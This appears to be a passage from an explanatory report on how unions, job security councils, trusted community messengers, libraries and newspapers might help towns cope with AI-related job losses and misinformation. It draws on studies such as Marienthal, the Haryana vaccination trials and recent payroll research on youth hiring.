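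A clause about "direct" results may be hard to enforce. If the university bought an AI tutoring system in the spring and cut twelve posts in the autumn because of a budget deficit, the union would have to show that the software caused the cuts. Employers also resist such clauses. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that unions have brought AI protections into contract talks and cites an arbitration ruling that illustrates employers' opposition.

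American unions mostly bargain with one employer at a time, so a company that agrees to limits on AI may worry about competitors that have not. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership is sometimes not enough, and that industry-wide agreements can help.

### Sweden's job security councils

Swedish unions and employers have used broad agreements of this kind to set up job security councils, which help people who lose their jobs find new ones. Employers pay for the councils under the agreements and run them jointly with unions. The two largest are TRR, for salaried staff in private companies, and TSL, for manual workers.

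When a Swedish company decides to cut jobs, it first negotiates with the union over who will go. By law it must have an economic reason and must normally lay off the newest employees first, though TUAC's *The Swedish Job Security Councils* notes that the company and the union can agree on a different order. The company then contacts its job security council. Caroline Soder, the head of the council TSL, told Apolitical that the council sends its own people to the workplace to inform those who are losing their jobs. These workers hear what will happen next from an organisation their union helps to run, often while they are still at work.

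People generally qualify if their employer is covered by the agreement and they have worked for about a year, whether or not they belong to a union. An adviser helps them decide what work to look for and apply for jobs, and the council may pay for a course. Some salaried staff also receive a supplement to their unemployment benefit. Since a 2022 reform, the state has offered basic help to people whose employers have no agreement.

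TRR found new jobs for 88% of the laid-off workers it helped in 2016, according to TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD. This figure alone doesn't show the council's effect, because its clients were salaried staff with a record of steady employment and many would have found work without it. If 75 in every 100 would have done so, to take an invented number, the council would deserve credit for 13 of the 88 jobs, but for only three if the number were 85. Some of the new jobs may also have paid less than the old ones. Researchers could better estimate the council's effect by comparing people who had worked just long enough to qualify with people who had narrowly missed out.

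OECD's *Back to Work* concludes that Sweden has been relatively successful in helping displaced workers, mainly because unions and employers share responsibility for restructuring. This supports the councils, but a review of one country can't easily separate their effect from that of its schools or economy.

The 88% also comes from an ordinary year. Between March and May 2020, as the pandemic spread, 32,000 more salaried staff received notice than in the same months of 2019, and applications to TRR doubled, according to Eurofound's *Job security councils* (2022). If AI removed similar office jobs from many companies at once, the council would face another surge in applications, and its advisers would have fewer vacancies in which to place people.

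### Who has no union

In 2025, 10.0% of American employees belonged to a union, half the share in 1983. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) shows how uneven membership is:

| Group of American employees | Union members, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Public sector | 32.9% |
| Private sector | 5.9% |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 12.6% |
| Aged 16 to 24 | 4.7% |
| Teaching, training and library jobs | 32.5% |
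| Office and administrative support jobs | 8.7% |
| Computer and mathematical jobs | 3.7% |
| Insurance industry | 1.2% |
| Finance industry | 0.8% |

Union membership is much more common in parts of Europe than in the United States. In 2017 Kim and Margalit put it at about a quarter of workers in Britain, a third in Italy and over half in Norway and Belgium, though these shares may have changed since. Sweden's three main union confederations have about 3.7 million members, according to 2023 figures from Soder's *The Swedish Job Security Councils*. That is roughly one member for every three residents, including children, compared with about one for every 23 in the United States. Some Swedish members may be students or retired, so the gap among people in work is probably somewhat smaller.

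American unions are strongest in schools, libraries and local government, and weakest in many of the offices where software can already do part of the work. A 23-year-old who processes insurance claims in Ohio probably has no union steward to ask about a rumour and no contract that limits what her employer can do with AI. Few young workers and few insurance workers belong to unions, but we can't combine the two rates to estimate how likely she is to be a member, because many young people work in restaurants and shops, which have few union members of any age.

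Even a good contract may not help people who have yet to be hired. If an insurer stops hiring trainees because AI can process the simpler claims, it has not broken any clause about layoffs, and the people it would have hired are not members of any union. Sweden's job security councils have a similar gap, since someone who has never had a steady job has not worked long enough to qualify.

Workers at a few American offices have begun to organise. In November 2026 the union IFPTE announced a three-year contract at Altshuler Berzon, which it called one of the first law firms to sign such an agreement with a member of the main union federation. The firm has long supported the labour movement and recognised the union voluntarily, so organising there was much easier than it would be at a typical bank or insurer.

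## Community groups and trusted messengers

A trusted messenger is someone who passes on information to people who already know and trust them. A 23-year-old insurance claims processor in Ohio may have no union steward, but she probably has a cousin, a hairdresser or a friend from church whose word she takes seriously. Several American organisations have tried to find such people and train them to share better information with their families and neighbours.

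The method relies on people listening to someone they know when they would ignore the same message from a stranger. PEN America's *Exploring How to Build Community-Level Resilience Against Disinformation* (2025) cites a 2023 poll in which 65% of Americans named friends and family when asked whom they trusted most for information about elections. The insurance clerk might delete an email from a fact-checking website unread, but she will probably listen to her cousin, and she can ask him how he knows. She would listen to him just the same if he were wrong, so the method only makes people better informed if the messengers have good information.

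Organisations can have this advantage too. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, residents turned to neighbourhood groups that had never expected to do disaster work, according to ANHD's *Social Resiliency and Superstorm Sandy*. Residents already trusted these groups, which had served the area for years.

### Finding and training messengers

PEN America, a writers' organisation that defends free expression, ran its programme in Phoenix, Miami and Dallas–Fort Worth. In each city it hired a local organiser, who approached groups people already belonged to or visited. Workshop hosts included a Baptist church, a teachers' union, a public library and a furniture shop. Corey Harris, who sits on Phoenix's veterans commission, came to a workshop because he trusted the organiser, so the programme recruited its messengers through the same kind of personal trust it wanted them to use with others.

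The first half of each workshop covered how false information spreads and what a varied news diet looks like. The trainers then asked everyone to think of someone they were worried about. In the second half, people worked in pairs to practise talking to that person. One might play a friend who had come to believe from social media that climate change was a conspiracy, while the other tried to interest the friend in other sources.

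Everyone took home a guidebook and was asked to encourage at least one person to try a new source of news. PEN America reasoned that people who rely on a few sources that confirm their views are more vulnerable to falsehoods. For the first four months, it surveyed messengers again within two weeks of the workshop.

WGCU's *To fight bad information, a project taps trusted messengers in immigrant communities* (2024) describes a smaller, six-week pilot in Florida that began with residents' questions. Its "information navigators" included a hair stylist whose clients shared conspiracy theories in Spanish. The project received more than 500 questions, and fewer than 20% were about rumours, which surprised the researchers. A messenger trained only to rebut falsehoods would have had little to offer most of the people who asked. People who regularly get help with ordinary questions may also turn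 to the same person when they receive an alarming message.

### What PEN America measured

Between June 2024 and February 2025, PEN America trained 501 messengers in 23 workshops. It asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how comfortable or prepared they felt about difficult conversations on news and disinformation. The average rose from 6.31 before the workshop to 8.18 at the end, then fell to 7.26 within two weeks, so about half of the gain had disappeared.

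PEN America received 165 surveys at the start of workshops and 150 at the end, each roughly a third of the number of people it trained. Those who stayed to fill in a form may have enjoyed the session more than the rest. The organisation also estimates that messengers held about 1,300 conversations, or 2.6 each, but it extrapolated this figure from the first four months.

Higher confidence may not be a good result in itself. When Xue and colleagues tested people with AI-made videos, those who overestimated their own accuracy were more willing to share the videos. PEN America did not test whether its messengers had become better at telling true claims from false ones.

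It did not survey the people they spoke to either, so the evidence on listeners consists of a few encouraging stories from people who were willing to be interviewed. Barbara James, in Dallas, began watching presidential debates with a friend and checking the candidates' claims. In Miami, Jaqueline Gil said a colleague who had relied on social media now sent her quotations and asked whether they were valid. Harris's relative did not change his news habits much, but the two found a way to talk without shouting.

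In its announcement, PEN America (2025) called the pilot "an effective model" for resisting disinformation, but the report itself acknowledges that the data were limited and recommends a larger programme that would measure both messengers and listeners. Such a programme could ask each volunteer to name two friends before the workshop, randomly choose one for the volunteer to talk to, and survey both friends a month later on true and false local claims. If the friends the volunteers talked to were better at telling the claims apart, the difference would be hard to attribute to the kind of person who volunteers.

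PEN America also came to doubt its request about news sources, and thought messengers might be more effective if they countered falsehoods on an issue they already cared about. Following more news sources would be little help to someone who has just heard a recording that sounds like the local head teacher and has to decide whether to forward it.

### Letting neighbours choose the messenger

People who volunteer for a workshop on disinformation may not be the ones their neighbours listen to. *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019) reports two large trials in India in which researchers instead asked residents who in their village was best at spreading news.

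The first trial covered 213 villages in the southern state of Karnataka, with about 200 households each. Interviewers asked up to 15 households in each village whom they should speak to if they wanted everyone to hear about a fair or a new loan. They also asked for the names of respected elders. The researchers then told three or five households in each village about a promotion in which anyone who rang a free number would win cash or a mobile phone. In some villages they picked these households at random, in others they chose elders, and in the rest they chose people neighbours had named as good spreaders of news.

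On average, 11.7 households called from villages where the researchers had told the news to the named spreaders, compared with 8.1 where they had told randomly chosen households and 6.9 where they had told elders. Calls varied so much between villages that the gap between the first two averages could be due to chance (p = 0.19). But some of the randomly chosen households were also good spreaders. When Banerjee and colleagues compared villages where at least one good spreader had heard the news with villages where none had, they found 65% more calls from the first group, a statistically significant difference.

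The study excluded one village from its analysis because a villager had put up posters there, and 106 households phoned in. The median village produced three calls. A noticeboard that people can easily see may spread information more effectively than well-connected neighbours.

It is surprising that villagers can name good spreaders, since they know little about who talks to whom beyond their own circle. Banerjee and colleagues measure how good a spreader someone is by the expected number of times that people hear a piece of news that starts with that person:

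$$DC_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_j (w^t)_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ passes the news to person $j$ in one round of conversation, and $T$ is the number of rounds before people lose interest. The term $(w^t)_{ij}$ is the expected number of times that $j$ hears the news in round $t$.

Suppose Meena has ten friends who each talk to two people, while Asha has four friends who each talk to ten. Everyone who knows a piece of news has a 50% chance of telling each of their contacts. After two rounds, people will have heard Meena's news an average of 5 + 5 = 10 times in total and Asha's 2 + 10 = 12 times, so Asha is the better spreader even though she has fewer friends.

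Banerjee and colleagues prove that if people simply keep count of how often they hear news that came from each person, their rankings of who is most influential will eventually match the true ones. The method should work less well in a town with deep social divisions, where people may know only who is influential on their own side. Organisers there would need to ask people on each side.

### Vaccination in Haryana

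The second trial used the method for health messages. It took place in 521 villages in the northern state of Haryana, in districts where at most about 40% of children were fully immunised. In each village, the researchers recruited six people and sent them two reminders a month, one by text and one by phone, about the next vaccination camp. Neighbours had chosen the messengers in three of the four groups of villages:

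| Who the messengers were | Children vaccinated at an average monthly camp |
|---|---|
| Heads of randomly picked households | 18.1 |
| People whom neighbours trusted for advice | 19.9 |
| People who were both trusted and good at spreading news | 20.5 |
| People who were good at spreading news | 23.0 |

Good spreaders brought in 27% more children than randomly picked messengers, and the gain held steady for a year. Text reminders to either a third or two thirds of the families who had already been to a camp had no detectable effect, even though they went to far more people than the six messengers in each village.

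The result for trusted people fits poorly with the theory behind trusted messengers. Neither group chosen for trust did measurably better than random households, though the trial could not rule out that they did as well as the good spreaders. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that looking for trustworthy people brought no gain, even for a decision that probably requires some trust. One possible reason is that trusted villagers were older and less sociable, but this can't explain why people who were both trusted and good spreaders seemed to do worse than good spreaders in general. Perhaps almost everyone in a village is trusted enough to announce the date of a vaccination camp.

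Correcting a falsehood may require more trust than spreading true information does. Both trials tested only the spread of true information, and neither measured whether people gave up a false belief. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers explain that they designed the phone promotion so that people could take part without trusting whoever told them about it. A reminder could help a mother in Haryana who had forgotten the vaccination date, but one who thought the vaccine would make her son infertile needed someone who could change her mind.

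The library course in Bihar provides better evidence on false beliefs, because the pupils' parents also became better at judging health claims. The pupils may have acted as trusted messengers at home, although the course's designers did not present it as a messenger programme. It would be useful to know whether a neighbour could do as much for an unrelated adult.

### Relief without a hierarchy

The relief network Occupy Sandy shows how quickly people can organise through ties they already have. Hurricane Sandy arrived on the evening of 29 October 2012. That night, a few members of Occupy Wall Street, a protest movement against income inequality, texted each other about how to help. Before sunrise they drove food to Red Hook, a badly damaged part of Brooklyn, and asked residents what they needed.

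About a week later, the network had 700 volunteers and was serving some 20,000 meals a day, according to *The Resilient Social Network* (Ambinder, Jennings and colleagues, 2013), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. By one official estimate, it eventually had 60,000 volunteers, more than four times as many as the American Red Cross deployed. The volunteers handed out warm clothes, cleared mould from houses and advised tenants on their rights. Someone noticed that people were donating things nobody needed, so he set up an Amazon wedding gift list of items residents had asked for. Within a month, donors had sent over $700,000 worth of supplies.

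Nobody was in charge of Occupy Sandy, and volunteers could open a new distribution site without permission, which made the network fast. It also drew on its founders' existing mailing lists, web designers and experience of working together. Churches lent kitchens and halls, and were familiar to residents who had never heard of the network.

The network relied mainly on social media to learn what people needed, but volunteers also knocked on doors. One recalled going around Brighton Beach, Brooklyn, in a group of four with a worksheet. Volunteers logged requests in a shared database and tracked each delivery until it arrived. In areas without electricity, they used posters and sticky notes. A small group read every Facebook post before it went out, which gave the network some protection against publishing a false report under its own name.

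Occupy Sandy had much less control over what volunteers told people face to face. At one meeting about mould, a woman introduced herself as a microbiologist and gave advice before others learned that she had not finished college. The president of one relief organisation said he worked with individual volunteers but would never formally partner with the network, because nobody could hold it to a promise. Federal disaster staff were less wary, and on the night before Christmas they rang the network for help with an older woman who had no heat. Five volunteers got her heating running.

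Ten months after the storm, 30 to 40 people were still active every day. The network had raised nearly $1.4 million and assigned a little under half of it to recovery projects. It kept contact details for tens of thousands of volunteers, and members were confident they could mobilise again. By then, some had advised new relief groups after tornadoes in Oklahoma and floods in Colorado.

Ambinder and colleagues relied largely on interviews with Occupy Sandy's members and partner organisations and on the network's own meeting notes. They did not compare neighbourhoods the network served with similar ones it missed. In *Grassroots Relief*, Douglas, Klinenberg and Koslov (2024) looked at informal responses to several storms and concluded only that these efforts, together with existing social infrastructure, made a difference in some places.

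The coronavirus pandemic led to the same thing on a much wider scale. In spring 2020, neighbours in many countries formed mutual aid groups, in which people help each other as equals rather than as donors and recipients. Many groups covered a few streets and ran on WhatsApp or Facebook. Members bought food and collected prescriptions for people who had to stay at home. Requests were easy to check when the person asking lived nearby and wanted a bag of shopping, and harder when someone asked for cash. Many groups faded once people could go out again, although some became food banks or permanent charities.

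### Questions in private chats

Conecta Arizona, one pandemic group that lasted, focused mainly on sharing information. It began in May 2020 as a WhatsApp chat that Maritza Félix started for her family to share news about the virus and debunk false claims. It grew into a Spanish-language news organisation with an audience of more than 100,000 people in Arizona and the neighbouring Mexican state of Sonora. Every weekday it hosts a casual WhatsApp conversation where people can ask about things they have seen. Its weekly sessions with a guest expert drew an average of 69 questions in 2024, according to PEN America, which gave it a grant.

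Volunteers in Taiwan have built a fact-checking system, Cofacts, that does not depend on one organiser. Members of the civic technology community g0v started it in 2016, and it works through LINE, the country's most popular messaging app. Someone who receives a doubtful message forwards it to the Cofacts chatbot, which searches a public database for the same or similar text. If a volunteer has already checked the claim, the chatbot returns the explanation and its sources. If not, the message can go on a list for volunteers to check.

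This gives fact-checkers a way to learn about rumours in private chats, which neither they nor a local reporter would otherwise see. It also divides the work sensibly, because a volunteer checks the claim about a food scare, but the family hears the answer from the daughter who pastes it into their chat rather than from a stranger.

There is good evidence that ordinary people can check many claims accurately. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of user-written corrections on X, reviews this research, including a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues in which a small, politically balanced group of ordinary people matched professional fact-checkers on contested political news. Another study found that crowds' ratings agreed more closely with those of journalism experts than with those of science experts, so crowds may be less reliable on medical rumours. Cofacts' volunteers also choose themselves,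 so they may not be politically balanced. These studies concern crowds in general and don't show how accurate Cofacts is or what share of Taiwan's false messages it reaches.

Fact-checking only some messages can do harm. *Two Fault Lines* describes an experiment in which putting warnings on some false headlines made unlabelled false headlines seem more accurate. People who are used to getting answers from a chatbot might likewise take the lack of one as a sign that a message is true. It would help if the chatbot replied that nobody had checked the message yet.

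A volunteer in Taipei has no advantage in checking a claim about a bridge on the other side of the island. Checking a new local rumour takes a volunteer who lives nearby or is willing to phone someone who does.

### Reaching a city of a million

If a city of one million people, 800,000 of them adults, repeated PEN America's entire programme, it would train 501 messengers in nine months, and they would have 1,300 conversations. Even if each conversation were with a different adult, they would reach about 0.16% of the city's adults, or one in 615.

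If ten people saw a fake at noon and its audience doubled every ten minutes, it would reach about 1,300 people by 1:10 p.m. If its audience doubled every hour, it would reach that many by 7 p.m. The Pikesville recording spread faster than in either example, though much of its audience was presumably outside the area.

To speak to a tenth of the city's adults at the same rate, organisers would need about 31,000 messengers and 1,400 workshops, which would take more than five years at five a week. Online events are quicker to fill. PEN America's six webinars drew 517 live attendances, slightly more than its 23 workshops combined. But it is difficult to sign people up for anything longer. Factchequeado, a Spanish-language fact-checking organisation that PEN America also funded, publicised a WhatsApp course to about 131,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts, and 260 people enrolled.

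These figures make the programme look worse than it is, because PEN America did not intend the conversations to counter a particular fake as it spread. If the conversations taught 1,300 people to ask somebody before forwarding an alarming message, that habit could slow many fakes. The messengers could also pass on corrections. If a reporter established at one o'clock that a recording was false, and each of the 501 messengers texted 20 different people, the correction would reach about 10,000 people within minutes, when only 640 had seen the fake. However, the friends of people who attend disinformation workshops may not be the people about to see the fake.

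Influencers could reach more people at once. American Press Institute's *3 case studies on creator newsroom collaborations* describes training that Factchequeado has designed for Latino creators. But influencers' followers may trust them without knowing them personally, and may not be able to ask them a question and get an answer.

The Indian method could give a city messengers in every neighbourhood. If organisers divided the city into 1,000 areas of 1,000 people, interviewed 17 households in each and recruited the six people with the most nominations in each area, they would have 6,000 messengers. If each told ten others, a message would reach 60,000 people. But this would take 17,000 interviews, and people in a block of flats may know less than villagers about who spreads news among their neighbours. Organisers could sensibly start with a few areas that have no newspaper and few other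 sources of news.

PEN America concluded from its own work that focusing on particular places is often unnecessary, because false information mostly spreads electronically, across city boundaries. Shared language or background can matter more than location, as it does for Conecta Arizona's audience on both sides of the US-Mexico border. This is a fair point about national falsehoods, but location matters for a rumour about one town's water supply, because a messenger who lives there can ask the waterworks and tell the neighbours what to do.

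Messengers spread information but usually can't verify it, so they depend on whoever supplies it. In Haryana, the information came from a research team working with the state government. A town would need a newsroom, a health department or a library to do the checking. A forger who got hold of the town's list of messengers could send them all a false alert in the organisers' name, so each messenger should have a number to ring to check anything urgent before passing it on.

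## What mass job loss does to local institutions

A large layoff takes money and members away from a town's newsroom, library and union branches in the same months that it sends residents to them with questions.

Suppose four hundred people, each paying $50 a month in union dues, lose their jobs at a warehouse in a town of 10,000. Their union branch loses $20,000 a month as soon as the wages stop, just when it has to bargain over redundancy pay. Within weeks, the car dealer and the furniture shop expect fewer customers and cut their advertising in the local paper. Sales tax receipts fall over the same period. Property tax revenue, which funds many American libraries, falls later, once empty buildings have lost value and the assessor has recorded the change. The library may therefore be busy for a year on its normal budget and still be busy the next year, when its budget shrinks.

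Whether people will keep taking part is harder to predict. Researchers who went to an Austrian village in 1931 found that people without work took part less, even though they had more free time to read, go to meetings and keep an eye on the council.

### The village of Marienthal

Marienthal, a village about twenty miles south-east of Vienna, had grown up around a textile factory that closed in 1929. More than two years later, only one family in five had anyone in regular work, and about three quarters lived on unemployment payments. In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel (1933) set out to study the unemployed community rather than the unemployed individual. Ten psychologists together spent about 120 working days there and compiled a file on each of the village's 478 families. They recorded the life histories of 62 people, asked 80 to write down how they spent a day, and collected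 figures that didn't depend on anyone's memory, such as library loans, newspaper subscriptions and club membership.

The researchers had a rule that none of them could be there only to observe. They handed out second-hand clothes, arranged free medical consultations and taught a course in pattern design, taking notes throughout, even during the consultations. This got them frank answers, though researchers today would need the patients' permission first.

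Between 1929 and 1931, loans from the workers' library fell by 49%, although the library had stopped charging for them and had taken over another village's books shortly before the factory closed. The average number of volumes borrowed per reader fell from 3.23 to 1.60. Jahoda and colleagues write that the library mainly lost readers, but these two figures imply that the number of readers hardly changed and that each borrowed about half as many books. In either case, people were reading less even though they had more time. A woman who knew most of the library's books told the researchers, "God knows, we have other problems these days!"

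Subscriptions to the *Arbeiterzeitung*, the Social Democrats' rather demanding newspaper, fell by 60% between 1927 and 1930. Price can't be the main explanation, because unemployed readers paid only four groschen a copy, while a lighter paper with the same politics cost ten and lost only 27% of its subscribers. Lazarsfeld wrote in 1932 that people left newspapers unread even when they got them free. The dates weaken the evidence, because 1927 was two years before the factory closed and some readers may have cancelled before then. Robert McMurry's account dates the same fall to 1929–1931, which would tie it more closely to the closure.

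Most clubs shrank too, although they had cut their fees for unemployed members to almost nothing:

| Organisation | Main attraction | Change in membership, 1927–1931 |
|---|---|---|
| German glee club | Singing | Down 62% |
| German athletic club | Sport | Down 52% |
| Social Democratic Party | Politics | Down 33% |
| Children's Friends | Children's activities | Down 25% |
| Workers' Cycling Club | Help with compulsory bicycle insurance | None |
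| Die Flamme, a cremation society | Help with funeral costs | Up 19% |

The glee club did worst, partly because many of its singers were office staff at the factory who left the village when the factory closed. The groups that kept their members or grew were mostly those that saved people money. A Catholic organisation that ran a nursery school also grew, while the nursery that the workers had built closed because they could no longer pay the teacher. About fifty women came to the researchers' pattern design course, which was so popular that the researchers extended it. People in Marienthal would still turn up for organised activities that were useful.

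The closure also seems to have led to more false accusations against villagers. In 1928 and 1929 the district authorities received nine anonymous accusations that somebody was working while drawing relief, three of them unfounded. Over the next two years they received 28, 21 of them unfounded. More villagers were drawing relief by then, so there were more people to accuse, but the number of true accusations rose only from six to seven. Rumours that a Czech industrialist would restart the looms also kept circulating, until hardly anyone believed them. Officials who knew the village well still thought the balance between public spirit and ill will was about the same as before, and one unemployed man wrote in his diary about a neighbour who offered his children soup.

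The researchers studied a single village and did not compare it with a similar one whose factory had stayed open. Some of the most active residents may also have moved away. Clavey argues in *Resiliency or Resignation* (2019) that readers have largely overlooked the study's political origins. It came out of Vienna when Social Democrats governed the city and many activists expected mass unemployment to make workers rebel. The finding of apathy disappointed these activists, so it is unlikely to be a result of wishful thinking.

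### When the neighbours still have jobs

Jahoda and colleagues warned that an unemployed person in a town where most people still work might behave differently. Jennie Brand and Sarah Burgard studied people in this position in *Job Displacement and Social Participation over the Lifecourse* (2008). They used a survey that followed people for more than 45 years after they finished high school in the US state of Wisconsin in 1957. They compared those who had lost a job through a layoff or closure with those who never had, and adjusted for earlier differences between the groups.

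People who lost a job between the ages of about 35 and 53 were around 35% less likely to take part afterwards in groups such as churches, charities and clubs. Those who lost a job closer to retirement took part about as much as others their age, perhaps because they could think of themselves as early retirees.

Brand and Burgard found that lower incomes and poorer mental health explained very little of the gap in participation, and that a single job loss was enough to produce it. A laid-off worker who soon finds another job may therefore still not return to the parish council or the football club, so a recovery in employment may not restore a town's groups.

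Suppose half of the four hundred warehouse workers would have belonged to a group if they had kept their jobs. A 35% drop in membership would leave 130 members instead of 200. The groups could probably survive that, unless most of the seventy missing members would have kept the accounts and unlocked the hall.

People who lost their jobs may have differed from those who kept them in ways the survey didn't measure. The study also followed only one generation in one state, and that generation was unusually likely to join groups. Younger Americans join fewer groups, so they might lose fewer ties after a layoff, or they might lose the only one they have.

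### Youngstown and Allentown

In September 1977 a steel company in Youngstown, Ohio, announced a closure that put about 5,000 people out of work, and other mills in the area closed over the next few years. The region around Allentown, Pennsylvania, had also depended on steel and lost it. Both cities had many associations. Safford's *Why the Garden Club Couldn't Save Youngstown* examines why their fortunes then diverged so sharply. According to the publisher's summary, Allentown transformed its existing companies, started new ones and attracted outside investment, while Youngstown fell into "a mean race to the bottom".

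Safford attributes the difference to how local leaders were connected. In Youngstown, clubs and charity boards mostly brought together people who already did business with each other, so when the steel economy failed, their civic and business networks failed together. In Allentown, civic organisations connected people who had little to do with each other in business, so they could still meet and plan when the old companies declined.

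A hypothetical example shows how much this overlap can matter. Two towns each have ten associations, each with ten board seats. In the first town, twenty people hold five seats each, and fifteen of them run the steel firm or the banks that lend to it. In the second, fifty people hold two seats each, and again fifteen work in steel or its banks. If those fifteen leave when the mill closes, the first town has to fill 75 of its 100 seats and the second only 30. Counting associations before the closure would not have revealed this difference. The second town also keeps 35 people from places like the hospital and the college who have already served on boards together, compared with five in the first.

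If Youngstown had as many associations as Allentown and still fared much worse, then having many associations is not enough to protect a city. But comparing the two cities can't establish which of their many other differences was responsible. Allentown is much closer to New York and Philadelphia, whose firms and commuters could bring in money, and its steel industry declined more slowly. Levine's *Why the Garden Club Couldn’t Save Youngstown*, a commentary on the book, connects Youngstown's political corruption with its weak civic infrastructure, but the corruption might also have deterred investors by itself.

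Shout Youngstown (2006), a local blog, reports that Safford modelled changes in average wages over several decades and looked at 38 other regions, which makes his pairing of the two cities less arbitrary. But a researcher who starts with two places whose paths diverged will always find differences between them, and some will look like causes. Safford could trace how leaders acted at particular moments, which makes his explanation more plausible than a bare comparison would. A stronger test would be to record who sits on which boards in forty cities, then see which cities cope best with later closures.

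### Newspapers and libraries in a recession

A recession puts the same pressures on institutions nationwide. Dick Tofel, an American industry consultant who co-founded the investigative newsroom ProPublica, told the Medill Local News Initiative in October 2026 that a recession would bring "an enormous number of failures very soon thereafter". Without one, he expects the current slow losses to continue.

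Analysts project that newspaper revenue will fall by about 5% in 2026 even without a recession. Suppose a weekly takes in $300,000 a year and spends $290,000. A 5% fall would turn its $10,000 surplus into a $5,000 loss, which a devoted owner might cover. If a recession cut revenue by another 15%, the loss would be almost $48,000, roughly the cost of a reporter. The owner could then lay off a reporter or close the paper, and a paper that lost its only reporter could verify little afterwards.

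Tofel's warning is one person's forecast, but the last long recession gives it some support. American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $45 billion in 2007 to less than $28 billion in 2009, by their trade association's count, and Denver's *Rocky Mountain News* closed in February 2009. Advertisers were already moving online, so the recession did not cause the whole fall. Ad revenue did not return when the economy recovered. If a new recession closed a few hundred weeklies, residents probably couldn't count on getting them back.

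Libraries, by contrast, had too many visitors. The federal survey of American public libraries counted about 1.59 billion visits in the 2009 budget year and 1.57 billion in 2010, both far more than a decade earlier. Library revenue fell by 3.5% after inflation in 2010. *Opportunity for All* (Becker et al., 2010) estimated that 30 million Americans had used library computers in the previous year for work or career purposes, such as looking for jobs.

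Unemployment reduced library use in Marienthal but increased it in the United States. One difference is that the workers' library lent books, while an American branch in 2009 also offered free internet access when many employers took applications only online. This fits the pattern among the Austrian clubs, which kept their members if they helped with an immediate need. Unemployed Americans also had some prospect of finding work, whereas Marienthal had almost no jobs to apply for.

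When people come to a library for help finding work, staff can also give them other information, such as a notice about a fake benefits website beside the computers where they fill in their claims. But if a branch has 10% more visitors and 4% fewer staff hours, it has about 13% less staff time for each visitor, and long conversations about suspicious messages may be the first help that staff cut.

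### What AI has done to jobs so far

AI has not yet caused job losses on anything like the scale of Marienthal or Youngstown. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and sorted occupations into fifths by how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth, compared with 6% across the whole sample.

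Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to its starting level, employment was therefore 19% lower in the exposed occupations than in the rest, which is the gap Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. It was 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

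Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each job requires, and some of the trends began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in their payroll data, which overrepresent big firms, than in national surveys. In a summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), they say they don't know whether the pattern will speed up, level off or reverse.

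France has a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French central bank, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI. Departures also fell, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring in office jobs dropped by 28%.

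Canadian researchers are more doubtful that AI is responsible. A recent Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. In an earlier paper for the same agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Mehdi and Frenette suggest other possible causes of recent trends, including the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. The Bank of Canada does find that the risk of unemployment has risen more in highly exposed occupations since 2019. As in the other two countries, this is because people in those occupations have had more trouble finding jobs, while they have continued to lose or leave jobs at about the same rate as workers in other occupations.

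In Marienthal, four families in five had nobody in regular work, whereas in the American payroll data, the occupations most exposed to AI employ more people than they did before ChatGPT. The research on Marienthal and Wisconsin is also about people who lost jobs. A graduate who takes two extra years to find a first job may join fewer groups as a result or just join them later, and neither study can show which.

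A fall in hiring weakens an institution slowly. A union branch with 200 members, 5% of whom leave each year, would normally recruit ten new employees a year to replace them. If recruitment fell by 28%, as French junior office hiring did, and nothing else changed, the branch would have about 178 members after ten years and would eventually settle at 144. If fewer members also left, as has happened with departures in France, the decline would be slower. The loss in any one year would be small, but the members would get older and the branch would have fewer people to take over as stewards.

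Job losses could still grow. Genre and Parpais reported on a central bank survey of about 7,000 companies in early 2026, in which French firms said they expected AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years.

### Job losses spread across many offices

*Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that employees in accounting, administration and secretarial work are the most exposed to AI in France. Almost every town has such jobs. A place the size of Marienthal might lose two jobs at the clinic, one at the garage and three at the council, rather than a whole factory. Most residents would still earn, pay taxes and buy the paper, and an unemployed bookkeeper would still have working neighbours. Local institutions should survive these losses much more easily than a factory closure.

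Local institutions may find job losses harder to notice when they are spread across many employers. When thirty employers each decide not to replace a clerk, nobody makes an announcement, and each applicant may blame themselves. The cause of the losses is also hard to establish. The French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) reports that the first redundancies attributed to AI are mainly in finance and IT, but that employers sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. A reporter who rang all thirty employers could find out how many posts had gone and what each employer said about them. In a town without a reporter, a librarian who helps with job applications might be the first to see the pattern.

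The clerks would also struggle to act together. Steelworkers in Youngstown shared an employer and, in many cases, a union. Thirty clerks who work for thirty different employers have no shared employer to bargain with and may never have met. Journal du Net reports that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate, so some of the clerks will have worked with colleagues in other cities and have few work friends nearby. Sweden's job security councils, which cover many employers under one agreement, would suit this kind of loss better than a contract with a single company.

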